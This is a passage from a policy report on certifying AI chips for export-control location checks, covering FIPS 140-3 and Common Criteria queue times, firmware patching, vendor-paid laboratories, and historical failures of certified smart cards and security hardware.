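### What a joint authority gains and demands

With a joint authority, there is only one certifier, so vendors can't seek out the most lenient one, although they can still choose among laboratories. Each government can also question the report before the authority issues the certificate, so neither has to trust the other's summary.

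Canada, the junior partner, gains the most from this arrangement because it can take part in decisions about US products that its agencies would probably buy anyway. A country such as Singapore might value the same position in a chip scheme, since its own reviewers could check the evidence for hidden functions.

In return, the partners have to agree on a standard, a list of algorithms and the meaning of each test, and they have to share vendors' secrets. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) has a section on validation when the two authorities do not both review the report, with a subsection on controlled unclassified information, a US label for sensitive material that is not classified. Design details of an advanced AI chip could easily qualify. If American rules prevented foreign reviewers from seeing how a chip stores its key, the other partners would be signing a certificate without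 being able to check this themselves, which a joint authority is supposed to avoid.

The partners also depend on each other's administrative work. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimated that about 15 people worked across the whole programme. He reported that during the US government shutdown in October 2025, reviewers counted as essential but the staff who handled fees did not. Some submissions cannot move forward until NIST receives its fee, so a US shutdown could delay a module that a Canadian agency is waiting for.

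The partnership is also uneven. NIST writes the standard, accredits the laboratories and collects the fees. That may be acceptable to Canada, which has cooperated closely with the United States on cryptography for decades. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands might expect more influence, since each makes something the AI chip supply chain needs. Adding them would bring more expertise and more chances to notice a bad report. It would also reveal the key-storage design of a leading AI chip to five governments, unless most of them agreed to let the others read it for them.

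## Certificates that arrive after the chip

A certificate is most useful to an export-control agency while the vendor is still selling the chip. Nvidia's H100 got its FIPS 140-3 certificate too late for that, about four years after the chip came out and 29 months after sec-certs first shows it in laboratory testing. By then Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

The H100 was apparently still with the laboratory in October 2025, according to a later sec-certs snapshot, so about 20 of those 29 months passed before the American and Canadian governments received the laboratory's report. NIST says the programme has no detailed information about a module at this stage and does not know when the report will arrive. The laboratory may have been testing throughout, or Nvidia may have been fixing problems and preparing documents. Either way, the government queue accounts for at most ten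 months of the H100's delay.

### The government queue

Once the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to a second list, which covers every module the two governments are processing. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* archives daily copies of that list. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025) gives a figure for September 2025.

| Date | Modules on the list | Source |
|---|---|---|
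| 24 October 2022 | 340 | sec-certs |
| 28 November 2023 | 189 | sec-certs |
| 23 May 2024 | 322 | sec-certs |
| 13 September 2024 | 238 | sec-certs |
| 8 December 2024 | 185 | sec-certs |
| 10 April 2025 | 182 | sec-certs |
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | Lawlor |
| 9 February 2026 | 281 | sec-certs |
| 10 July 2026 | 272 | sec-certs |
| 22 August 2026 | 196 | sec-certs |
| 10 September 2026 | 198 | sec-certs |
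| 21 September 2026 | 202 | sec-certs |
| 30 November 2026 | 181 | NIST |

The earlier totals mix modules under FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3. All the totals include modules whose laboratory or vendor has to act next, so they overstate the number waiting for a reviewer.

The length of the list doesn't reliably predict the wait. The list was about as long in November 2023 as in September 2026, but modules moved through it far more slowly in 2023. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, which draws on an automated monitoring project, reports that FIPS 140-3 modules waited 625 days in November 2023 and 728 days in May 2024, while FIPS 140-2 modules waited about 400 days throughout. The programme had started accepting FIPS 140-3 modules for review in 2022 and, by Corsec's count, had finished only 19.

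Corsec does not define when its waits begin and end. The histories of individual modules are clearer, though these few may not be typical.

| Module | Joined the list | Wait for a reviewer | Total time on the list | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple corecrypto v12 | October 2022 | 452 days | At least 656 days | sec-certs |
| SafeLogic CryptoComply | April 2024 | 126 days | 139 days to the final stage | sec-certs |
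| AWS Nitro Card engine | May 2025 | 329 days | 377 days to the final stage | sec-certs |
| Intel FNIC module | June 2025 | 250 days | 341 days to the final stage | sec-certs |
| Nvidia Vera PSC | August 2026 | 26 days | At least 77 days | sec-certs |

A module can also go back to waiting after a reviewer has looked at it. According to sec-certs, one from SUSE, a Linux company, joined the list in May 2023 and was still there 1,093 days later, after going back to waiting for a reviewer three times.

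In October 2025 Lawlor said the programme aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of the year and clear it by mid-2026, partly through "focused reviews" of some modules, such as Level 1 software. It seems to have missed both targets. The Intel module had waited more than six months by the end of 2025, and on 24 July 2026 at least 37 modules still needed a reviewer, according to sec-certs.

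The queue for a reviewer had nearly disappeared by 30 November, a few months late. Only 13 of the 172 modules that NIST named were waiting, nine of them for less than five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had waited since 2025, and the list doesn't include a reason.

The review itself can still take months. On 30 November, 69 of the named modules were under review, a few of them since July or August, and another 52 were waiting for laboratories to answer reviewers' comments. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reports that SafeLogic submitted its newer module to the programme on 19 May 2026. The module was still in the comment stage more than six months later. A vendor that submits a chip now should probably allow at least half a year.

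Published estimates range from about a year to 30 months. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives 18 to 30 months, including nearly two years before review begins. Encryption Consulting's *Why the FIPS 140-3 Transition Is Harder Than It Looks* gives 12 to 18 months and calls the wait a structural feature of the process, though the shrinking queue suggests otherwise. Neither supports its figure with data. ABI's estimate fits the waits of spring 2024 but not those of late 2026. Lawlor estimates about a year for a typical Level 1 module, including two to four months of testing. He cites no cases either, but his figure agrees with the two modules from 2025 in the table.

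### Interim certificates and the end of FIPS 140-2

In February 2024 the programme offered interim certificates so that vendors could avoid the queue. Vendors could request one for a FIPS 140-3 module they had submitted before 1 January 2024, and it lasted two years instead of five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) explains that reviewers examined these modules less rigorously, so the certificates gave less assurance. Corsec warned that agencies might not accept them.

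Processing began in June 2024, and the list fell from 322 modules in May to 185 in December. But Lawlor judged that the measure had not significantly shortened timelines, and by February 2026 the list had risen back to 281. One reason may be that interim certificates postponed part of the work. A vendor that wanted the full five years had to submit an updated report, and the first interim certificates were due to expire in June 2026.

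A certificate under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, stayed active for five years or until 21 September 2026, whichever came first, under a rule quoted in atsec's *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2022). A certificate issued in September 2024 therefore lasted two years at most. The programme moves expired modules to a "historical" list and still supports buying and using them for existing systems.

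These certificates ended because the standard had changed, even if nobody had found a fault in the product. Certificates for AI chips could end the same way. If a government made a current certificate a licence condition, it would have to decide what to do about thousands of installed chips when the standard expired. Owners could update the chips' firmware but not the circuits that protect the key.

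### Common Criteria evaluations

The Common Criteria seems to have no comparable public record of waiting times. The international list shows when each certificate took effect but not when the evaluation began, so it can't be used to calculate how long evaluations take at each assurance level. ENISA's figure of three person-months for testing a smart-card chip at AVA_VAN.5 measures the labour for only part of the evaluation. It does not show how long a vendor spends answering questions or waiting for the laboratory and the certifier.

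Governments that set up a chip scheme could easily fix this by publishing the date each evaluation starts. Otherwise, they would have to rely on estimates from vendors and laboratories, both of which have reasons to make the process look quick or burdensome.

### A chip on a one-year cycle

Nvidia announced its Blackwell generation two years after Hopper, the generation of the H100, and has since said it aims for a new generation every year. The timeline below follows an imaginary chip on that yearly cycle. It assumes four months of laboratory testing, the top of Lawlor's range for Level 1 modules, and a year for the government stage, as for the modules submitted in 2025.

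| Month | Event | What the evaluation covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chip ships with firmware 1.0, and the laboratory starts testing | Nothing yet |
| 4 | The laboratory submits its report | Firmware 1.0, awaiting a certificate |
| 6 | The vendor fixes a serious flaw and releases firmware 1.1 | Firmware 1.0 only |
| 12 | The successor chip ships | Nothing on the successor |
| 16 | The governments issue the certificate | Firmware 1.0, which owners should have replaced ten months earlier |

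If the government stage took six months, the certificate would arrive in month 10, before the successor but after the patch. With the 728-day wait of May 2024, it would arrive around month 28, after two successors had shipped. Four months of testing is also optimistic for a GPU, since the H100 seems to have spent about 20 months at that stage.

A legal deadline for location checks would force an export-control agency to choose between two bad options. If it required the certificate before export, the vendor in the table would lose 16 months of foreign sales, which is longer than the chip's time as the newest model. If it let exports start first, many of the chips would leave before anyone had confirmed that their location checks worked.

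The month of the patch is invented, because chip makers do not seem to publish how often they change the firmware that a certificate would cover. But software vendors already run into this problem. Geomys, which maintains the cryptographic module for the Go programming language, reported in *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) that version 1.0.0 had been under government review since 4 December 2025 and that it had already released the successor, version 1.26.0.

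The successor could not be added to the government's list because it still lacked the separate certificate for its random number source. NIST had asked for more, and the laboratory had apparently not collected data that a new test procedure might require. Geomys added that the procedure did not seem to be publicly documented. The queue figures do not include this delay.

### The patch dilemma

Once firmware 1.1 is out, every owner of the imaginary chip must choose between running firmware that no laboratory has examined and staying on version 1.0, which has a known flaw. Most owners of security products would install the patch, because the flaw puts them at risk. A smuggler might prefer the flaw, especially if it exposes the location key, and could justify keeping it by citing a licence condition that requires certified firmware.

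Governments could require the newest firmware instead. That would fix the known flaw, but the certificate would no longer describe the chips in use. An importing state might object, because a patch could add a hidden function after the laboratory has finished checking for them.

With attestation, someone has to decide on the day of the patch whether the verifier's list of approved firmware contains the certified version 1.0, the patched version 1.1, or both. The vendor may also make the chip reject old firmware. This stops a smuggler from reinstalling 1.0 to bring back the flaw, but it also stops honest owners from running the version that was certified.

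If a vendor patches its firmware often, certification can permanently lag behind the current version. Suppose, for illustration, that the vendor releases firmware every three months and each version takes six months to certify. The newest certified version will always be two releases behind, even if the certifier is never late.

### Re-evaluating only the changes

Under the Common Criteria, vendors can extend a certificate to a changed product through a process called assurance continuity. The vendor writes an analysis of what it changed and how the change affects security. If the certifier agrees that the change is minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's record without a new evaluation. If the change is major, a laboratory re-evaluates the affected parts and reuses its earlier results for the rest.

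FIPS 140 has similar shortcuts. Corsec lists a limited set of updates that are permitted even for interim certificates, including one for fixing publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Lawlor advises vendors to plan for such fixes over the whole five years.

This is much cheaper than starting again, but it depends heavily on the vendor's description of its own change. A one-line edit to the code that checks incoming commands could let an owner obtain signatures the chip should refuse. The certifier would need to know the firmware well enough to notice, and every state that recognised the certificate would also be relying on the certifier's judgement. For AI chips, it would be safer to treat any change to the code that handles the location key as major, even if this slows some urgent fixes.

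The EU scheme also lets a vendor have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product, then use that procedure for certain updates, including fixes for critical flaws. This gets fixes to owners faster, but it means trusting the vendor's process before anyone outside the company has seen the patch.

### Certifying a stable core once

A vendor could instead certify only the chip's security core, keep it unchanged while the surrounding firmware changes, and use composite evaluation for later products. The vendor could also have the core tested in an earlier chip so that the certificate is ready before the next generation ships.

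Lawlor recommends the smallest usable boundary and reuse of the same boundary, and notes that vendors earn nothing extra for a larger scope.

That is sensible commercial advice, but it could produce a weak certificate for a location check. The smallest boundary might leave out the core's connection to the processor and would leave out most of the code that changes. A design flaw in the core would also appear in every generation that reused it, possibly in circuits that no patch could repair.

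### Issuing a provisional certificate

Governments could copy the interim certificates of 2024 and issue a provisional chip certificate as soon as the laboratory finishes its work. In the timeline above, the provisional certificate could arrive in month 4, and the full review could follow.

If a new generation of AI chips arrives every year, a two-year provisional certificate would cover most of the period in which a chip sells well. Many chips would leave the country after only the lighter review. If the full review then found that owners could extract the key, the governments could withdraw the certificate but could not easily get the chips back.

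Provisional certificates are less risky where a mistake can be reversed. A government might accept one for firmware, which the vendor can replace remotely, but insist on a full review of the key storage. It would also have to finish that review before the provisional certificate expired. The queue in 2026 suggests that certifiers can struggle to meet that deadline when many vendors return at the same time.

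### Limiting the evaluation in advance

France and Germany have tried another approach that fixes the evaluators' workload before they start. ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022) sets out how their cybersecurity agencies recognise each other's certificates from these shorter evaluations. The default workload is 25 person-days, plus 10 if cryptography is essential to the product's security. Two evaluators could complete 35 person-days in less than four weeks, although preparation and the certifier's review would add to that time.

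The laboratory checks that the claimed security functions exist, reviews the user guides, analyses the cryptography and tries to break into the product. It must be allowed to run tests that destroy the product. It then presents its findings to the certifier, which can demand more tests before the developer is told the result.

The vendor may not change the product during the evaluation, even to correct a bug. This makes it clear which version was certified, but a vendor whose product fails must fix it and start the evaluation again, which is tolerable when an evaluation takes weeks. Evaluating four firmware releases a year at 35 person-days each would take 140 person-days per chip model, though the agreement allows a smaller workload for re-evaluations.

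The tests would be too shallow for the chip's key storage. The agreement targets AVA_VAN.3, two levels below the top, and normally limits the whole evaluation to 60 person-days, including cryptography. ENISA's figure of three person-months for a smart-card chip would take up roughly all of that time, and a GPU's security core may be harder to examine. If a product is too large to evaluate within the limit, the agreement requires the laboratory to split it into separate projects or seek another kind of evaluation.

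Fixed-time evaluation suits the firmware around a core that has already passed a longer test. ANSSI and BSI agreed to recognise updates to a certificate in the same way as the original. A chip scheme would need the same arrangement to avoid a separate check of each release in every member state.

The agreement offers only limited evidence that this would work among a larger group. It covered two neighbouring governments, was not legally binding, and allowed either to leave on four weeks' notice. Either could decline a certificate if its own national method applied to that type of product. The agencies postponed the question of reviewing each other's work until the end of the initial two-year term.

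## Laboratories paid by vendors, and certified products that failed

Outside researchers have extracted secret keys from certified smart cards, security chips and bank hardware, sometimes with cheap equipment. Vendors choose and pay the laboratories that test their products. This is a weakness, and critics often blame it, but it explains only some of the failures. A chip scheme that changed only how laboratories are paid would probably repeat the rest.

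### Why a laboratory might go easy on a vendor

Governments once did this testing themselves. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace today's schemes to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense. The report recommended that experts test a system on behalf of the agency responsible for it. The National Security Agency evaluated products under the standard that followed. Under FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria, commercial laboratories took over the work. Murdoch and colleagues expect vendors to prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

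*Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that a vendor entering the American Common Criteria scheme could pick any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price. Mutual recognition also lets vendors choose laboratories in any other state that issues certificates, and all members then accept the certificate.

Besides the certification body's review, the schemes' main safeguard is that a laboratory can lose its licence for consistently poor work. In 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Laboratories with high standards complained that they lost business by being strict.

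That threat could be weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory earns €5 million a year, €1 million of it from one chip vendor. If strict testing raises the chance that the vendor leaves by ten percentage points, it costs the laboratory an average of €100,000 a year. Losing its licence would cost the full €5 million, so leniency is more profitable unless it raises the yearly chance of losing the licence by at least two percentage points. If the vendor supplied half the laboratory's revenue, the threshold would be five points. Reputation and professional pride also matter, but so few companies design AI chips that a specialised laboratory could easily depend on one of them.

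### What the evidence supports

Vendors' choice of laboratory is well documented, but its effect on results is mostly inferred. Strict laboratories have an interest in complaining about lax rivals. There is no evidence, in any of the failures described below, that a laboratory knowingly passed a bad product to keep a customer. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, argue that payment by vendors encourages laboratories to certify products that should fail. Their study covers thousands of certificates but does not compare laboratories, so it cannot test this argument.

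There is better evidence that national schemes differ in strictness, which they must for vendors to shop between countries. When a smart card is built on a certified chip, the German and Dutch schemes require the oldest certificate in the chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) compared the ages of the certificates that smart cards relied on. The age exceeded 18 months in about 1% of Dutch cases, 19% of French, 23% of German and 57% of Spanish. The French figure fell to 4% for products certified since 2020. The researchers had no clear explanation for the gaps and noted that some reassessments may not be public. The figures also do not show that any vendor chose a country because its scheme was lax.

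Vendors also influence what the laboratory examines. According to GAO, when a laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation and had to fix only the flaws in the remaining features. Janovsky and colleagues found that some vendors narrowed the certified scope after a vulnerability was discovered instead of repairing the product. One certificate for a network camera rests on the assumption that attackers cannot connect anything to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested such a connection.

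An honest laboratory could have issued a favourable report in each of these cases. If the link between an AI chip's security core and its processor failed a test, the vendor could likewise exclude the link from the evaluation and seek a certificate for the core alone. Changing who pays the laboratory would not prevent this. Governments would have to set the evaluation's scope themselves, for instance in a protection profile that requires the link to be included.

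### The PIN terminals

The critics' best example comes from shop card terminals. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) describe attacks on two widely used PIN-entry devices, on which customers type their bank card PIN. According to their *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Visa had approved both, and one of them, the Ingenico i3300, was also supposed to have passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

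The protection profile required terminals to resist the addition of anything that could tap the PIN. On the i3300, a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room for the tapping device. ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes the researchers as saying the attack should have cost $25,000. Criminals were using a similar attack before the study came out.

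The flaw was clearly within the scope of the profile. When the researchers tried to find out what had gone wrong, nobody would give them the certification report or the name of the laboratory. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the device, but no government certifier had reviewed the work. The British banking body that ran the approval scheme called its devices Common Criteria "evaluated", while vendors advertised them as certified.

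In this case, the vendor paid the laboratory, no certifier oversaw the laboratory's work, and no report was made public. Even so, the secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the laboratory was lenient or incompetent. A government that relies on certificates for AI chips can at least avoid this problem by accepting only products on the official international list.

### Strong hardware with uncertified software

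Banks stored their most sensitive keys in the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant add-on card for computers. Its hardware was certified at FIPS 140 Level 4, the highest level, with a tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The certificate did not cover the banking software IBM supplied for the card. Murdoch and colleagues explain how an attacker could use that software to bypass all the physical defences.

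The device encrypted important keys with a 112-bit key made of two 56-bit halves. It also generated separate 56-bit keys for compatibility with older equipment, and an attacker could find one of those by trying every possibility. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker asks the device for two 56-bit keys and works out their values, which took two days in 2001.
2. The attacker has the software join them into one 112-bit key. The software does not check whether the two halves belong together.
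3. The attacker exports the bank's keys, encrypted under this new key. The device allows this because the key is long enough.
4. The attacker, who knows both halves, decrypts the bank's keys on another computer.

Every command was legitimate on its own. The hardware evaluation could not have revealed the problem, because the rules that mattered to the banks were in the software. A certified security core inside an uncertified GPU would be exposed to the same kind of attack if software outside the certified boundary could send the core commands.

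### Flaws in certified chips and cards

Outside researchers also found each of the flaws in the next table. Details of the Taiwanese case come from SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, a website by the researchers who broke the keys. *sec-certs*, by Janovsky and colleagues, describes the 2017 and 2019 flaws.

| Failure | Certified product | Flaw | Within the certified scope? |
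|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's citizen cards, 2013 | Renesas chip, EAL 4 with additions (Germany); Chunghwa Telecom card, FIPS 140-2 Level 2 (US and Canada) | The chip's random-number generator got stuck | Partly: the card's certificate excluded a mode without safety checks |
| ROCA, 2017 | Infineon chips, Common Criteria | A software library generated weak keys | Yes, where the certificate included the library |
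| TPM-Fail, 2019 | STMicroelectronics security chip, Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 | Signing times leaked information about the key | Apparently, since signing is a core function |
| Minerva, 2019 | Athena smart card, Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 | Signing times leaked information about the key | Apparently for the card; its certified library included functions without protection |
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Infineon security chips, Common Criteria | One step in signing leaked the key | Yes, where the certificate included the library |

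#### Random numbers that repeated

Taiwan's government issued the citizen cards for digital signatures. Each card generated an RSA key from two large prime numbers, published their product, and kept the primes secret. Nobody can feasibly split a good product back into its primes, but if two cards choose the same prime, it is easy to find. For example, if one card publishes 77 (7 × 11) and another publishes 91 (7 × 13), the largest number that divides both is 7, and division then gives 11 and 13.

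The researchers downloaded more than two million public keys and broke 184 of them. The generator had often repeated a short pattern, as in 001001001, so different cards produced the same supposedly random prime. One prime appeared in 46 keys.

SmartFacts found no evidence that any of the evaluations assessed the quality of the generator's design. The German certification report stated that the card's software "shall" process the generator's raw output, but nothing forced the software developer to do this. The card could run with or without a check for obvious generator failures. The FIPS certificate applied only to the mode with the check, and Taiwan's issuing authority estimated that about 10,000 cards had been issued in the other mode by mistake.

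An AI chip scheme could prevent that last error. Attestation can report a chip's mode, so a verifier could reject any chip outside its certified configuration.

The authority responded slowly. After the researchers reported the shared primes in April 2012, it replaced only the affected cards and revoked their digital certificates. By September 2013, it had begun contacting 408 registration offices to trace and replace the rest of the vulnerable batch.

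#### Signatures that took too long or too little time

TPM-Fail, Minerva and EUCLEAK all exploit ECDSA, a signature method that needs a new secret number, k, for each signature. If the time a chip takes to sign depends on k, an attacker can learn about k by timing the chip and use that information to calculate the secret key.

In the Minerva case, the library used by the Athena card offered both secure functions and faster ones that were not protected against timing measurements. The card's developer had probably used the faster ones by mistake. The library's documentation described the difference, so the error was in how the card used a certified part, which is the kind of error composite evaluation is meant to catch.

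These flaws matter for location checks because a chip's owner can time every signature with better instruments than the landmark has. A laboratory should therefore test whether signing time varies with k. A constant signing time would also give the landmark a more reliable figure to subtract.

#### Fourteen years and 80 evaluations

EUCLEAK exploited the division by k, which took Infineon's software a different amount of time depending on the numbers involved. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab showed that someone with physical access could recover the key from a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in to accounts. He had first studied the software on another company's card, which had a similar Infineon chip and let him run his own programs. By his count, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

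If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would have been about 0.02% (0.9^80). Either each evaluation had almost no chance of finding it or, more plausibly, the evaluations were not independent. A laboratory that tests a product built on a certified chip reuses the earlier results, so 80 certificates may rest on far fewer fresh examinations of the code. Laboratories also share methods and lists of known attacks, and a gap in those would mislead an honest laboratory as easily as a lax one. Capture by vendors is therefore a weak explanation for this failure.

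The attack needs expensive equipment and considerable skill. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), about another brand of security key that used Infineon's library, rates its severity at 4.9 out of 10. That is reasonable for a login device, which an attacker would have to steal first, but much too low for a location check, where the likely attacker already owns the chip. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the security firm NCC Group's work in late 2024 on reproducing the attack.

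#### How fast certifiers reacted

After EUCLEAK, Germany's BSI issued three new certificates in 2024 for Infineon security chips with updated software. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI was still analysing other products based on Infineon's chips and libraries. BSI said updates could fix some products, while owners of others might have to manage the risk.

The international list does not record why a certificate ended early, so it is hard to tell how quickly certifiers acted in the earlier cases. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year and could link only two of them to a published vulnerability. A government relying on AI chip certificates would need to know immediately when one was withdrawn, and why.

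### What thousands of certificates show

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky and colleagues checked 5,356 Common Criteria certificates against the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 products, or about 7%. The true share is certainly higher, because their program could match only 684 of the products to a product record in the database, and the smart-card industry seldom reports flaws there.

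About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate. Some of those products may have included a fix, but the public documents usually don't include this information.

The study also tested whether deeper evaluation goes with fewer or milder flaws. It used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (more of one always goes with less of the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1.

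| Measure of the evaluation | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with their average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Search for weaknesses (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Products that went through deeper evaluation had slightly milder flaws but hardly fewer. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, which seems overstated for figures of this size. Deeper evaluation may also not be the cause, since vendors that pay for it may write better software anyway. Assessed procedures for flaw remediation, which the CCRA recognises on top of EAL 2, showed no such benefit, although vendors with good procedures may report more flaws.

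For AI chips, the study's biggest limitation is that this analysis excluded smart cards, the certified products most similar to a GPU's security core, because the database held only two distinct smart-card vulnerabilities. The study therefore offers little evidence on whether AVA_VAN.5 would make such a core safer.

#### One component under many products

*Chain of trust* reports that by November 2023, about 62% of smart-card products reused a component from another certified product, compared with less than 3% of other products. Of the smart cards with valid certificates, 23% relied on at least one of the ten components with the most dependents, all of them chips. Across the whole record, 77 other products relied directly or indirectly on an Infineon chip with the ROCA library, more than on any other component.

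A reference to a component does not prove that a product uses the flawed part of it, and the researchers' software misread roughly one reference in ten. They therefore checked several groups of related products by hand. On average, a critical flaw in a group's most widely used component could have spread to about 70% of the group.

ROCA shows how hard it can be to trace such a flaw. On 20 June 2017 an Austrian company sent EU governments a warning that named two vulnerable products and the firm that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia did not realise that its identity cards had the same weakness until early September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards. The Austrian products and the Estonian card shared the library but used different certified chips, so references between certificates would not have led from one to the other.

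Janovsky and colleagues also found 14 products that relied on a component whose certificate had already been archived when the product's own certificate was issued. One medical network device received new certificates until June 2023, although the certificate for the smart card inside it had been archived almost three years earlier. The researchers could not tell whether the certifiers had overlooked this or the documents were out of date.

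If several GPU makers bought a security core from one supplier, they would create the same kind of dependence. Each chip's certificate should therefore list the exact versions of its libraries and circuits. When someone finds a flaw, every member state could then check within minutes whether it was exposed, without waiting for a vendor to work out whom to warn.

### The case for evaluation

Evaluations also catch flaws before products go on sale, and these successes rarely become public. American officials told GAO that laboratories found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. If that average held for all 127 products the scheme had evaluated by February 2006, the evaluations had prompted roughly 250 to 380 fixes. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had also improved how they developed products.

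Known failures are also a biased sample, because the flaws that laboratories find never become conference papers or news stories. A fair test would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, but nobody seems to have done this for security chips.

The officials' figures deserve caution because they were describing their own programme and did not say how serious the flaws were. GAO criticised the scheme for not collecting data on findings and fixes, which laboratories kept confidential under nondisclosure agreements with vendors. It suggested publishing summary figures. A chip scheme could require publication from the start, and should break the figures down by laboratory to show whether any laboratory never finds flaws.

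### Would the proposed remedies work?

More government review can counter a laboratory's bias toward the vendors that pay it, and it would have helped with the PIN terminals, but government review did not help with Taiwan's cards. The German government had certified the chip, and the American and Canadian governments had certified the card, but all three relied on laboratory reports that would omit whatever the laboratories had missed.

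Governments could go further and attack a sample of products themselves, as the National Security Agency once did. The main limit would be staff. GAO reported that the American scheme lost about ten reviewers in fiscal year 2005 and needed 12 to 24 months to train a replacement, while five to seven new products entered evaluation every month. An AI chip scheme might have only a few chip models to evaluate each year, so a small government team could reasonably examine how every one stores its cryptographic keys.

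Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory when other parties have to rely on the result. If the certifier assigned the laboratory, a laboratory would no longer win repeat business by going easy on a vendor. But few laboratories can test at this level, and a vendor as large as Nvidia could still complain about a strict one. Rotating laboratories regularly would also expose the chip's secrets to more people. One compromise would be to keep the same laboratory for most of the work and have the certifier assign a second one to attack the key storage.

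Pooled fees would complement assignment. Each vendor would pay into a fund, and the certifier would pay the laboratories from it. Most of the money might still come from Nvidia, but no laboratory's income would depend on pleasing it. With a fixed fee, however, a laboratory earns the same for a shallow search as for a thorough one. The certifier could offset this with a bonus for finding serious flaws. No evidence from an existing security scheme shows how well this would work.

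Publishing certification reports has had mixed results. The certificate for Taiwan's cards stated the restriction to one mode, but thousands of cards were issued in the other. The people who discovered Minerva did use public certification documents to trace the fault to the library beneath the card. Attackers can use these documents too. In 2021, researchers trying to break the chip in Google's Titan security key used public reports to find smart cards with similar chips that were easier to experiment on. As with published chip designs, openness probably still does more good than harm. Janovsky and colleagues also recommend disclosing the analyses vendors use to justify changes to a certified product. In some of the updates they read, the vendor had dismissed a known vulnerability as out of scope and kept the reasons confidential.

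The failures above most directly support rewarding outside researchers, because outsiders found all of them. But those researchers worked with public keys or with cards and tokens that anyone could afford. A data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of euros, and an attack on its key may destroy dozens of GPUs, so vendors or governments would have to lend researchers chips, including samples with known test keys.

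A reward for finding flaws could not outbid smugglers. If an extracted key let a smuggler earn an extra €10,000 on each of 1,000 chips, the extraction method would be worth €10 million, far more than a typical prize. The reward would have to attract people who would never sell to a smuggler but who currently have neither a reason to look for flaws nor the hardware to do so. They would also need legal protection and a firm date after which they could publish. Without that date, a vendor could pay them and leave the flaw unfixed.

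## National-security exceptions and distrust between certifying states

A government may refuse a foreign certificate even when the laboratory did its work well. Recognition agreements allow this where national law or classified information is involved, and both can apply to a feature that enforces export controls. Governments may also distrust the certifiers, because several belong to agencies that break into foreign systems.

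### What the agreements exempt

Article 3 of the CCRA lets members decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national, international or European law, or if they are considering the product for a use that involves protecting classified information. In the 2000 text, the exception for classified information applies "in respect of that application only", so an agency could reject a firewall for a secret network while its government still accepted the certificate for ordinary offices. The exception for conflicts with law has no such limit.

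The European wording is similar. Under the 1999 SOG-IS agreement, members had "no obligation" to recognise a certificate for a classified use, and under the 2010 version they "may decline" to, which makes little practical difference. Both the CCRA and the 2010 SOG-IS agreement also let members make separate arrangements for sensitive government systems. According to the CCRA's preamble, the Article 3 exceptions do not apply to those arrangements, so a few allies could negotiate narrower exceptions for chips.

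The CCRA lets a member leave a refused product off its published list, so a vendor might learn of the refusal only by noticing the omission. France and Germany are more open about their fixed-time certificates. Under the ANSSI agreement, each agency publishes the national test methods that could lead it to refuse a certificate and marks the exceptions on its product list. Vendors of AI chips would benefit from the same warning before paying for an evaluation.

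### How states apply their own conditions

The United States can recognise a foreign certificate and still decline to buy the product. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), US agencies must choose commercial products for national-security systems from the Product Compliant List. These systems include those used for intelligence, military command and classified information. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the American Common Criteria scheme run by the National Security Agency (NSA), keeps the list.

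CSEC's *NIAP-Approved PP Certifications* (2019) describes how a product evaluated under CSEC, Sweden's certification body, can be submitted for NIAP's American list. CSEC notifies NIAP before the evaluation starts and checks that the laboratory has followed NIAP's rulings on the protection profile. The vendor or another interested party then sends NIAP the certificate and four other documents, including a laboratory test report that CSEC does not review. NIAP may carry out further reviews, which can lead to a partial re-evaluation and another fee. CSEC warns that its certificate does not guarantee a place on the list.

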